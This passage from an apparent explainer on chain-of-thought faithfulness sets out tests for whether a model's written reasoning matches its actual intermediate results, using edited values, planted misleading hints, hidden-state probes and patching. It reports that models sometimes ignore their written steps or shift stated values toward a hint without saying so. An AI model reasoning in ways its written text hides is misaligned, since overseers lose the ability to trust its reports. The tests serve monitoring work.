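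The unfinished versions are mostly readable. The model also passes vectors from one revision to the next, but the researchers could limit these to a mixture of fairly likely tokens without lowering its performance. Most of those tokens were guesses at the final text or close to it. A second model was about as good at inferring DiffusionGemma's behavior from its final text as it was for Gemma 4, an ordinary model built on the same base design. The vanishing digit is therefore a reason to keep the unfinished versions, but it doesn't show that the model's intermediate results are usually hidden.

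### A test sequence for a pipeline

A developer without access to the model's hidden states can run these tests in order:

1. Make the model state each result that a later step needs, in a fixed format. Recompute the results from the original inputs with code, a trusted source or a different model.
2. Ask for the final answer without written steps. If the model gets it right, it has another route to the answer, so score these problems separately in the next test.
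3. Change one stated value per problem in a few hundred problems, and run unedited controls. Count how often the model follows the edit, ignores it, openly corrects it or gives some other answer.
4. Repeat the edits with a final step that sees only the changed value and the conditions it needs. If the model now follows many more of them, the original question was providing another route or a reason to reject the edit.
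5. Add a misleading suggestion to some of the prompts. Check whether the stated values change to fit it, even if the model never mentions it.

With access to hidden states, the developer can add three more:

6. Train a probe for the intermediate value and test it on new problems. Compare it with the text, especially where the text is wrong. If the probe finds the right value and the text does not contain it, the model may have lost the result while writing.
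7. Replace the hidden states behind the stated value with states from a run that produced another value. Try several layers, and include patches at random positions and patches of a fact that the model certainly needs.
8. Before using a probe as a live alarm, compare it with simple rules based on the text, such as its length.

The remedy depends on which test fails. If stated values are often wrong but the model follows them, the pipeline needs to check each value before the next step uses it. If the values are right but the model ignores edits to them, the developer can run the next step in code or give the model only the value and the conditions it needs. If the model openly corrects bad edits, forcing it to use the edited values could make the pipeline worse. The developer should repeat the edit test after changing models, because in the code task the largest Qwen3 model ignored its written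 steps far more often than the smallest.
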